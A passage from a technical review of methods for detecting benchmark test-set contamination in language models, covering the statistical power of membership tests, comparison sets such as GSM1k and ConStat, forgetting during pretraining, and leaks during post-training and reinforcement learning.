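| 0.5 | 64% | 91% | 35% | 22% | 7% |
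| 0.2 | 56% | none | 88% | 56% | 18% |
| 0.07 | 52% | none | none | none | 50% |

"None" means the test would probably miss even a leak of the whole benchmark. With a good detector (e = 1), an auditor of a 500-item benchmark can expect to find a leak of 11% of the items, but with e = 0.2 the leak would have to cover 56%. In a contest with 30 problems, an auditor can expect to find only a large leak, and only with a good detector.

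The separation in the last row is close to what most probability scores achieved on the Pile. At that separation, detecting a complete leak takes nearly 1,300 items. Dataset inference needed a similar number, 1,000 texts, for the hardest parts of the Pile, though it combined many scores and used a looser threshold. Detecting a leak of 10% would take a hundred times as many items, and few benchmarks are that large.

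These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, the formula holds only if the auditor knows exactly how clean items score. An auditor who estimates this from n₀ unseen items has to replace m with 1/(1/m + 1/n₀). With 500 benchmark items and 250 unseen ones, this reduces m from 500 to 167 and raises the smallest detectable leak at e = 1 from 11% to 19%.

Second, the formula underestimated the number of items required when Shihab and colleagues tested it. They randomly split collections of news or Wikipedia articles in half, trained small models on one half, and measured e. They then used the formula to calculate how many articles a test would need to detect a leaked fraction of 20% with 80% power. Nine combinations of model and collection passed their validity checks, which included checking that a classifier reading only the text could not tell the two halves apart. The actual power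 in these nine ranged from 1% to 74%.

The estimates of e mostly held up on new articles, so they were probably not the main cause. The models had trained on four copies of each article, which made e so large (1.7 to 3.5) that the formula gave a required sample of only 14 to 72 articles. Its bell-curve approximation is least reliable for such small samples. Shihab and colleagues suspect that both the approximation and an overly cautious significance test contributed, but they did not separate the two effects. The 45% for a 30-item benchmark is therefore a rough guide at best.

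Simulating the actual test on the measured scores worked better than the formula. In eight of the nine cases, the simulation gave a sample size of between 30 and 120 articles, and the test's power was 79% to 92%. In the ninth, the simulation gave no sample size. The formula had given 22 articles for that case, which resulted in a power of 1%.

Both methods need items the model is known to have seen and matching items it has not seen. An outside auditor of a closed model rarely has either, so e is unknown and the auditor can't say how small a leak the test would have found.

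A corpus search can find a single leaked item among 5,000 by matching its text in the training data, so the limit does not apply to it. The limit also applies differently when seen items produce an outcome that clean ones never do, because one such outcome is enough to show a leak. A long, exact completion that no model could have guessed comes close to being such an outcome.

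## Can comparing scores reveal leaks that leave no other trace?

Comparing scores can reveal a leak even if the model cannot recite the leaked items and the probabilities the model assigns to them barely changed, as long as the leak raised the benchmark score more than scores on comparable items. The auditor checks only whether the model scores higher than its ability warrants, not how the items leaked. The method misses a leak that raises scores on the comparison items just as much, so what it misses depends on which items the auditor chooses.

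| What the auditor compares with the ferry item | What a lower score there suggests | The leak escapes if the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| The bus version (answer 43) | The model remembers the wording | The content of the item |
| The same ferry with 60 passengers, of whom a quarter get off before 9 get on (answer 54) | It remembers the answer | How to solve this problem |
| A new word problem of similar difficulty | It gained only on the benchmark's own items | How to solve this kind of problem |
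| A different arithmetic benchmark | It gained only on this benchmark | Skills that also help on the other benchmark |

The method also needs many items. In the earlier example of a 200-item benchmark, 50 leaked items raised the score from 60% to 70%. If the auditor compares this score with the score on 200 new problems, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so the 10-point gap is barely distinguishable from chance. A leak of 25 items would add 5 points, and the auditor would probably miss it.

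### New problems written to match

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitate GSM8K, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that many steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers then removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

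GSM1k seems to match GSM8K closely. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Braun cites GSM1k as an approximate example of a fair comparison set.

Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k's new problems, while the frontier models of the time did about equally well on both benchmarks. For a model that solves 70% of the problems, the difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a drop of two or three points in one model could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when many models show the same drop.

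The frontier models may have seen GSM8K even though they scored equally well on the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong model can solve new problems whether or not the old ones leaked. A model that scores near the maximum also has little room to show a gap.

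*Olmo 3* illustrates this limit at both ends of the scale. It compares runs of one stage of training with and without decontamination. Scores on DROP and one version of SQuAD were higher with the contaminated data. But on a set of LeetCode programming problems, the model scored close to 0 in both runs, and on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD it scored near the maximum in both. Leaked test items may not explain all of the difference on DROP and SQuAD, because the filter also removed the benchmarks' training sets, which are legitimate to train on.

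The GSM1k gaps also only partly match other signs of a leak. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps. The Llemma models, however, had almost no gap, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, although it assigned GSM8K a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model, which scored the model's reasoning during training, passed on the correct steps without the questions. If so, the comparison detected an answer-only leak that a probability test would probably have missed.

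### Problems published after training

An easier method is to compare scores on old problems with scores on ones that appeared after the model's training data ended. *LiveMedBench* (2026) did this with medical cases, and 32 of 38 models scored lower on the newer cases than on the full set. The largest drop was only about 4%, and the paper attributes the drops to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge. A model trained before a treatment guideline changed can get new cases wrong even if no old case leaked.

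The result also depends on how the questions were written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of questions from research papers with known dates. For one kind, they blanked out terms in the abstracts. When the paper was newer than their training data, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on one set of abstracts, and three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on another. For the other kind, a language model turned theorems from the papers into multi-step problems. Eight models scored 2.2 points higher on average on problems from the newer papers.

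They also had a language model restate 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench without changing the solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the newer problems in their original wording, but showed no clear drop on the newer ones after restatement. Restating the older problems didn't change whether they were in the training data, so the absence of a drop doesn't show that they hadn't leaked. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that scores may have been higher on newer papers because those papers contain more trivial results. A change in difficulty like that could hide a leak or look like one.

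### ConStat and the correction for difficulty

Rewording can change the difficulty of an item as well. In one reanalysis of published results, clean models scored about 21 points lower on reworded HellaSwag items than on the originals. An auditor who took that gap at face value would accuse every model. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for difficulty by checking how other models do on the same two sets:

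1. Choose a reference benchmark to compare with the original, and a group of reference models. They used 20 models from well-known developers and added an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. Run the reference models on both benchmarks and fit a smooth curve, H, that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the reference benchmark.
3. Calculate how far the suspected model exceeds the prediction:

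   δ = (score on the original) − H(score on the reference benchmark).

4. Repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the models and items, to find out whether chance could explain δ.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the original benchmark, but the model scores 72%, so δ is 35 points.

The kind of gain δ measures depends on the reference benchmark. A reference made of reworded original items reveals gains tied to the wording. One made of new items that a language model writes in the same style reveals gains tied to the individual items. A different benchmark for the same skill reveals gains tied to the original benchmark as a whole, which Dekoninck and colleagues consider the least serious kind.

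The researchers tested the method on 61 models fine-tuned on benchmark items, either in the original wording or reworded. The comparison with rewordings flagged 89.1% of the models that had seen the original wording, and the comparison with new items flagged 98.4% of all 61. The best of five other detectors reached 84.8% and 70.5%, respectively, even though they had tuned it on clean items that an auditor would not normally have. All 61 models had trained on test items in some form, so these figures don't include a false alarm rate.

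None of the 20 public reference models had a significant gain tied to wording. In the comparison using new items, Mistral 7B scored about 8 points too high on GSM8K, and so did Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge. Yi-34B, a public model outside the reference group, scored about 6 points too high on both ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

Comparisons between different benchmarks are harder to interpret. Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than its MathQA score predicted. But a model can write out its reasoning on GSM8K, while on MathQA, as Dekoninck and colleagues ran it, the model had to choose an option immediately. They suspect that this difference explains much of the gap, because Microsoft trained Phi-2 with a focus on reasoning.

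The reference models used for the correction may be contaminated too. If a leak had raised all their scores by 5 points, a suspected model with the same 5-point gain would look normal. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral 7B. They kept Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B despite signs of contamination, to avoid more false alarms, although this meant they might miss some leaks. They also warn that GPT-4 Turbo can't be tested reliably on the new items because it wrote them, and a model probably scores higher on items it wrote.

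### How much a rewording hides

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much of a leak's benefit carries over to reworded problems. They fine-tuned four small models, with four random seeds each, on 1,000 records that included 100 GSM8K test problems in their published wording. Then they tested the models on those problems, on unseen rewordings of them, and on 100 problems that had not leaked.

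Scores were 25 points higher on the leaked wording than on the unleaked problems, and 19 points higher on the rewordings. An auditor who compares the leaked wording with the rewordings sees only the 6-point difference and misses about 76% of the gain. The 95% interval for that share runs from 50% to 113%, so the rewordings may have gained as much as the originals. One model, StableLM 2, gained 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 on the rewordings, so it would have passed the audit.

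The leak was far more concentrated than an accidental one would be, and the share may differ in large models. In one of the four, much of the "gain" arose because fine-tuning hurt the model's performance on everything except the leaked problems. But the ConStat experiments support the same conclusion. In the contaminated GSM8K models that the rewordings exposed, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when measured against new items as when measured against the rewordings.

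A rewording can also leave the memorised part untouched. Opoku and Banahene first reworded only the questions in ARC-Challenge, not the answer options. After training on 100 questions with the text of their correct answers, StableLM 2 gained 49 points on the originals and 51 on the rewordings. When they reworded the options as well, the gain on the rewordings was 24 points.

More drastic changes to the benchmark would expose more contamination, but they also make the comparison less fair. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tested many ways of rewriting a benchmark and found that light changes kept results close to those on the original but gave little protection against contamination, while heavy changes did the reverse.

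Opoku and Banahene also audited five public models on 200 items each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge and found no sign of a leak. They counted a gap as evidence of a leak only if it stood out from the gap on a small private set of new problems, reworded in the same way. In simulations, this rule detected an artificial 10-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. A rule that ignored the private set detected it at least 95% of the time, but could not have distinguished a leak from rewording that made the problems harder.

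A score gap also can't show which items leaked. A model that solves the ferry problem but fails the bus version may have made an ordinary mistake. OLMo 2 7B, one of the audited models, did better or worse on the original than on its rewordings for 58 of 200 GSM8K problems, although the average difference was only 1.5 points.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* checks whether a model scores higher on damaged questions, when one would expect it to score lower. Several copies of the model each delete parts of a question, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant details, and another copy answers from the combined results. If the answering model scores higher than it does with one faithful copy of the question, the test treats this as a sign that the fragments revived a memory of the item. This assumes that the faithful copy loses almost nothing. If it does lose something, several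 damaged versions could together supply the missing information and raise the score without any leak.

### Scores on the items that didn't leak

Developers often compare scores within the benchmark, as Singh and colleagues do to estimate performance gain. Even if the search finds every leaked item, this comparison understates the leak's effect when the benefit spreads to other items, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with murder mysteries.

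Suppose a model can solve 60% of the ferry benchmark unaided, and 100 of the benchmark's 200 items leak. The model gets all of the leaked items right. It also picks up the style of the problems, which raises its score on the other 100 to 75% and brings its overall score to 87.5%. A developer whose search found every leaked item would report 75% as the clean score and 12.5 points as the effect of the leak, but the true effect is 27.5 points, because the model would have scored 60% without the leak.

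New items in the same style would have the same problem, since the model might do better on those too. ConStat's validation doesn't rule this out. Its estimates of δ agreed closely with the true effect, which Dekoninck and colleagues measured as the gap between the leaked half of a benchmark and the other half, so any gain shared by both halves would not have been counted. Comparing scores with those on a different benchmark could reveal such a gain, but the gain is also most likely to be confused with the effect of a difference in format there.

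### Taking away the written reasoning

A model that writes out its steps can solve the ferry problem and a renumbered version equally well, even if it has memorised the answer to one of them. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore make the model answer at once. They start an open model's response with "The final answer is" and let the model complete it, and they ask closed models for the answer alone. They then compare scores on the original problems with scores on versions that have new numbers and a new setting. They expect training on a leaked item, even a reworded one, to create a shortcut from the question's meaning to its answer that still works after rewording but fails when the numbers change.

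The table shows the accuracy of two models on seen and unseen problems. The seen problems come from the MATH and GSM8K training sets, which the models' developers had disclosed using for training. GSM1k supplies the unseen problems, because its makers had kept them private.

| Model and problems | Renumbered | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 31.3% | 49.3% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 20.4% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
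| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 21.7% | 29.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1k | 22.2% | 23.3% | not run |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1k | 18.3% | 16.0% | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K, with written reasoning | 96.2% | 95.8% | 94.6% |

The last row shows why they cut off the reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math solved 42.3% of the reworded GSM8K problems and 33.2% of the renumbered ones, but with reasoning the gap disappeared.

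In these runs, the models were trained on the original problems and tested on rewordings, the reverse of a reworded leak. Lan and colleagues also studied the realistic case by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math on six rewordings of each problem in half of Omni-MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and testing it on the original wording. In a sample of 1,000 problems, it solved 26.7% of the originals and 16.7% of the versions with new numbers. On the half that had not leaked, the difference was not significant. The method still detected the leak in another model when half of the training variants had new numbers as well as new wording.

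A model that can do the arithmetic without written steps could plausibly be flagged by mistake, since it can reach the answer 43 without having memorized it. Lan and colleagues call this ability a "superpower" and use the renumbered problems to control for it, because such a model should do as well with 60 passengers as with 48. The control fails if the new numbers are harder to handle without written steps. For example, taking a seventh from 91 is harder that way than taking a third from 48, though both are trivial on paper. Equal scores with written reasoning can't rule this out, and neither can the human raters who judged at least 93% of the pairs equally difficult. The GSM1k results are better evidence because renumbering made little difference there, but they cover only two models and school-level arithmetic.

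The method can also miss leaks, especially when the auditor sees only the model's answers. A completion test had given strong evidence that MATH-500 leaked into the base version of Qwen2.5-Math. Yet when Lan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, it solved 34.0% of the original problems and 32.4% of the renumbered ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The leak showed only in the probabilities the model assigned to the correct answers.

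They convert each p-value into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1:

C = B / (B + 1), where B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) for p below about 0.37, and B = 1 otherwise.

A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71. This is an upper limit on the probability of contamination for someone who thought it 50% likely beforehand, and the true probability may be much lower. On MATH-500, GPT-4o solved 38.0% of the original problems and 32.9% of the renumbered ones, with a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1 solved 39.6% and 37.6%, with a confidence of 0.55. Lan and colleagues don't claim that the difference between the two models' results reflects their training data. They also expect that it may become harder to stop closed models from writing out their reasoning by instruction alone.

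### Contamination, or only its effect?

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as an inflated score that doesn't carry over to similar tests, whatever the cause. They argue that because people use benchmarks to compare models, a leak matters only if it makes the comparison less reliable. Some overlap with a benchmark is almost certain, since models train on so much text. Their definition also covers inflation without any leak. The three top-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard in May 2024 scored about 7 points too high on GSM8K, possibly because people had picked the best-scoring models out of thousands.

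Lan and colleagues reason similarly about training on variants. If practice on many renumbered ferry problems lets a model solve versions it has never seen, they consider that a real ability and want their test to classify the model as clean.

Angulo and colleagues would not always agree, because they also count distributional contamination, in which a model follows a familiar pattern without the intended reasoning. They point to models that do well on new word problems but often fail when someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Such a model would get the same undeserved score on a comparison set that follows the familiar pattern.

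Which of the two definitions to use depends partly on the purpose. A buyer choosing between two models cares mostly about inflated scores. A developer who has to remove leaked items from the training data, or an auditor checking a claim that there were none, needs evidence about the data. A score gap is weak evidence of leaked items, because a harder comparison set or selecting a model by its benchmark score can produce the same gap. A strong model can also have seen every item and show no gap.

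## Does later training erase the signs of a leak?

Later training can erase the signs of a leak, and in experiments it has sometimes erased the benefit too and sometimes not. Every detector except a corpus search examines the finished model, which may have trained for hundreds of thousands of steps since the leak. If the model has forgotten the ferry item, a clean result is wrong about the model's history but harmless, because the leak no longer inflates the score. If the model still benefits from the leak and only the signs have faded, the result is misleading.

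### Forgetting during pretraining

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data, each between 4 and 144 times, and compared accuracy on these questions with accuracy on 10,000 questions they had left out. One model had 774 million parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by a common rule of thumb called the Chinchilla rule. It scored 15 points higher on questions inserted only four times than on those left out.

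The advantage from leaked questions shrank as the model trained on more data. In one experiment, a model with 124 million parameters saw all the leaked questions between its first 2.5 billion and its first 5 billion tokens. After another 2.5 billion tokens, it still did better on the leaked questions, however often they had been repeated. After 12.5 billion, the advantage had gone, even for questions it had seen 144 times. The gap in loss between leaked and unseen questions, which a simple probability test measures, narrowed over the same period. Missing the leak in the final model would have been harmless, because the leak no longer raised the model's score.

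Later training can also erase most of the gain from a leak in larger models. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks into the training data of a partly trained OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining normal training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. No significant gain remained on two of the benchmarks, and about 2 points remained on each of the other two.

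How fast a model forgets depends partly on the later data. When the researchers trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, the loss gap stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Copies of test questions spread evenly across training also left a stronger effect than copies concentrated near the end. A test item that many websites have copied would probably turn up throughout training, so it may be harder to forget than an item from a single leaked file.

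Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. The share of an update made at step t₁ that directly remains in the weights at step t₂ is

w = (1 − γλ) multiplied over all the steps from t₁ + 1 to t₂,

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of the earlier update, and 100,000 steps keep about 5%. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues therefore estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. This is a rough argument, since early data also influences what a model learns later. It offers no reassurance about leaks near the end of training.

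### Dilution and recitation

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied the same question on MATH, where a model has to write out a solution instead of choosing an option. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the test set. Further training on fresh text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones, which suggests that the fresh text was diluting the leak. The effect switched from lowering the loss to raising it at 32 copies in the smallest model and at one copy in a model with 93 million parameters.

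Fine-tuning on MATH's ordinary training set also had opposite effects, lowering the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raising it for those that had seen more. But it usually lowered the loss on altered problems that no model had seen, so the contaminated models seem to have been learning to solve such problems while forgetting the memorised solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a drop in test accuracy after fine-tuning, which developers normally regard as damage, may sometimes mean that the effects of a leak are wearing off.

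These gains came from recitation. Accuracy fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. A model that relies on recitation has to get every token right, which becomes harder as the solution gets longer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at position t in a memorised solution roughly follows

loss(t) = E + A · t^(−α),

so that each token becomes easier to predict as more of the solution is in place, down to a floor E. The probability of reproducing the whole solution by random sampling is exp(−the sum of these losses). With a floor of 0.01, the floor alone limits this probability to 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. Only if E is close to zero and α is above 1, as happened with many copies, does the probability level off instead of falling towards zero.

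A model that always picks its most likely token can avoid this problem, as long as the memorised token remains the most likely. For the largest model with 316 copies, switching from always picking the top token to ordinary random sampling cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. Failing to recite a long competition solution is therefore weaker evidence against a leak than failing to recite the ferry item's short one. These models are tiny by current standards, and a large model could also solve many of the problems without reciting anything.

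### Benefits that return after post-training

The experiments by Bordt and colleagues ended with pretraining. Developers then put a model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, together known as post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) found that post-training can bring back a benefit from contamination that seemed to have disappeared.

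The researchers took four existing models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens also included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. By the end of pretraining, the contaminated versions scored about the same as the clean ones. Both versions then went through the same post-training on clean data, either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the contaminated versions were ahead by more than 2 points in every reported comparison except one, and by as much as 4 points in the smallest model.

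None of these gaps is convincing alone. If two models each solve 60% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and repeating the training could shift the scores further. But nearly all the gaps favour the contaminated model. Magar and Schwartz found something similar in BERT, where early leaks helped after fine-tuning even though the model had shown little sign of memorising them.

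After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as a real improvement in ability. That is more plausible for HumanEval than for GSMPlus. GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K problems, so a model could do better on it by remembering the originals. If models do this, an auditor who compares their GSM8K and GSMPlus scores will underestimate the leak.

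Kocyigit and Yildirim did not run any detectors, so it is unclear whether the signs of the leak returned along with the score gain. But their result means that a developer who compares scores before post-training can find no effect and still release a model with an inflated score.

### Reinforcement learning after a leak

The trace can also fade faster than the benefit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned two models on data that included a random half of the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, with solutions by a stronger model. The other half served as unseen items. They then trained both models further with reinforcement learning on other problems. The table compares these models' average scores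 with those of models trained only on clean data.

| Model and stage | Clean fine-tuning | Contaminated fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before reinforcement learning | 38.41% | 47.23% | 8.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 40.53% | 45.55% | 5.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 33.25% | 40.68% | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 35.37% | 41.68% | 6.31 |

Wang and colleagues report that Qwen kept a 7.14-point gain from contamination, but they compare the contaminated model after reinforcement learning with the clean model before that training. When both models are compared after reinforcement learning, the gain is about 5 points. Some of the benefit may have faded, but more than half remained.

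The next table shows the average AUROC of seven of the detectors. Max-K% works like Min-K% but averages over the most likely tokens instead of the least likely. The last column comes from a separate experiment on four models that could already reason well before the leak.

| Detector | Qwen, before reinforcement learning | Qwen, after | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, with a reference model | 89.1% | 80.1% | 52–66% |
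| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% | 55–63% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% | 55–62% |
| Max-K% | 69.8% | 52.4% | 51–59% |
| CDD | 55.8% | 55.3% | 50–56% |
| Completion test | 52.8% | 52.2% | 50–57% |
| Altered neighbours | 50.7% | 50.4% | 46–53% |

All ten averages fell after reinforcement learning. The last three detectors in the table hardly changed, but only because they had missed most of the leak from the start. LiRA still worked fairly well at 80%, though it depends on a suitable reference model. With longer reinforcement learning, the loss, Min-K% and Max-K% detectors all dropped to about 50%. Wang and colleagues note that some published reasoning models have had far more of this training than the models they tested.

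The scores fell because the gap in probability between seen and unseen items narrowed. The detectors had to use the model's own solutions, since an auditor would not have the reasoning used in training. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.20 in the model's solution to the ferry item and −0.35 in its solution to a similar unseen problem. Reinforcement learning makes the model more certain of its solutions, and the lower value has more room to rise. If the values rise to −0.12 and −0.14, a detector can barely tell the problems apart, although the model may solve the ferry item as reliably as before. Further fine-tuning on clean data did not narrow the gap in this way, so extra training alone does not explain the change.

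### Leaks that come last

In the experiment on reasoning models, the leak was the final stage of training, so no later training could have hidden it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on the leaked questions with worked reasoning. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, yet most detectors performed close to chance.

Training on the leaked half raised the models' confidence in their solutions to both the leaked and the unseen halves by about the same amount. As with the MuSR mysteries, a detector that compares the two halves therefore finds little difference. Wang and colleagues think the models had learned how to reason about such problems instead of memorising particular solutions.

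It is less clear how much of the gain came from the leak. The researchers compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, so the gain could include the effect of ordinary practice on competition problems. The detectors were also tested without the reasoning text that the models had trained on, and might have found a clearer trace with it.

### Leaks in the reinforcement-learning stage

Test items can also leak into reinforcement learning itself, where the model has no official solution to imitate. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, tested whether such a leak can raise scores without leaving a trace in the model's probabilities. They put 64 MATH-500 problems among 640 practice problems for Qwen2-7B and held out another 64.

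| Training | AUROC of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 90.8% |

The reinforcement learning made the official solutions less likely, but by the same amount for seen and unseen problems, so the change did not help identify which ones had leaked. The gap in accuracy between the two groups grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.9. Most of the increase came from the unseen problems, where accuracy fell from 13.2% to 8.8%, while accuracy on the seen ones rose from 14.1% to 17.0%. The leak may have done more to prevent a decline than to improve accuracy.

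Leaks during reinforcement learning may also have little effect on scores. When Wang and colleagues added benchmark questions to the reinforcement learning of a Qwen model fine-tuned on clean data, it averaged 39.72%, slightly below the 40.53% it reached with clean practice problems. Llama scored about 2 points higher with the leak. The training was short, so longer runs might have had a larger effect.

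Researchers have designed detectors for this kind of leak that look for a loss of variety. A model that has repeatedly earned rewards on a problem tends to settle on a few ways of solving it. Tao and colleagues measure this with a method called Self-Critique:

1. Ask the model to solve the problem, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, record the entropy, H = −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. It is 0 when the model is certain and rises with its uncertainty.
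2. Show the model its own solution and ask for a different one. Record the entropy again.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two series of values, and reduce it if the solutions differ in length. A high value suggests that the model could not leave its practised path.

The method's average AUROC was 70% on one 7-billion-parameter model and 64% on another, while perplexity, Min-K% and CDD scored between 42% and 53%. Two of the four test collections were AIME contests with only 15 seen and 15 unseen problems each, so an AUROC of 72% on either has a standard error of about 9 points. The method also needs token probabilities, although the probabilities of the three most likely tokens at each position were nearly enough.

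*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a second detector, Min-kNN Distance, which needs only the model's answers. The researchers designed it after observing that models often settle on several patterns of reasoning for a problem. They generate 32 solutions, measure how far each is from its nearest neighbour as a share of their length, and average the ten smallest distances. A low average suggests a leak.

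Suppose a model gives four solutions to the ferry item. Two calculate two thirds of 48 and differ in 10% of their tokens. The other two subtract 16 from 48 and differ in 15%. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15, which are low even though the two pairs differ considerably from each other. CDD would probably miss this pattern, because it counts only solutions that are almost identical to the most likely one.

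Over eight models, Min-kNN Distance had an average AUROC of 70%, compared with 47% for CDD and 51% for Self-Critique. Tao and colleagues reported much higher scores for Self-Critique. Even with the same two kinds of logic puzzle and the same two base models, it scored between 43% and 54% in this comparison, against 63% to 67% in their study, so its success may depend on details of the training.

Min-kNN Distance's average score may overstate how well it works. For four of the eight models, the seen problems came from the models' training data and the unseen ones mostly from competition benchmarks, which could differ in difficulty or style. Plain perplexity scored 72% on two of these models, which suggests the two groups did differ. The other four models are a fairer test because their seen and unseen problems were puzzles of the same kind. On those, Min-kNN Distance scored between 57% and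 80%.

When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased 300 practice problems before testing one of the models, the method's AUROC fell only from 72% to 71%. As with LogitTrace, this is only indirect evidence about reworded leaks, because the model had trained on the original wording. The method also scored 76% on problems used to distil another reasoning model, although the completion test on DeepSeek's distilled models had found almost nothing.

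An auditor who also has the model from before reinforcement learning can compare the two versions directly. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes an audit that does this, checking, among other things, whether the model's success on a problem has changed. Developers often release only the final model, which makes this comparison impossible. Wang and colleagues therefore ask them to publish more of the versions saved during training.
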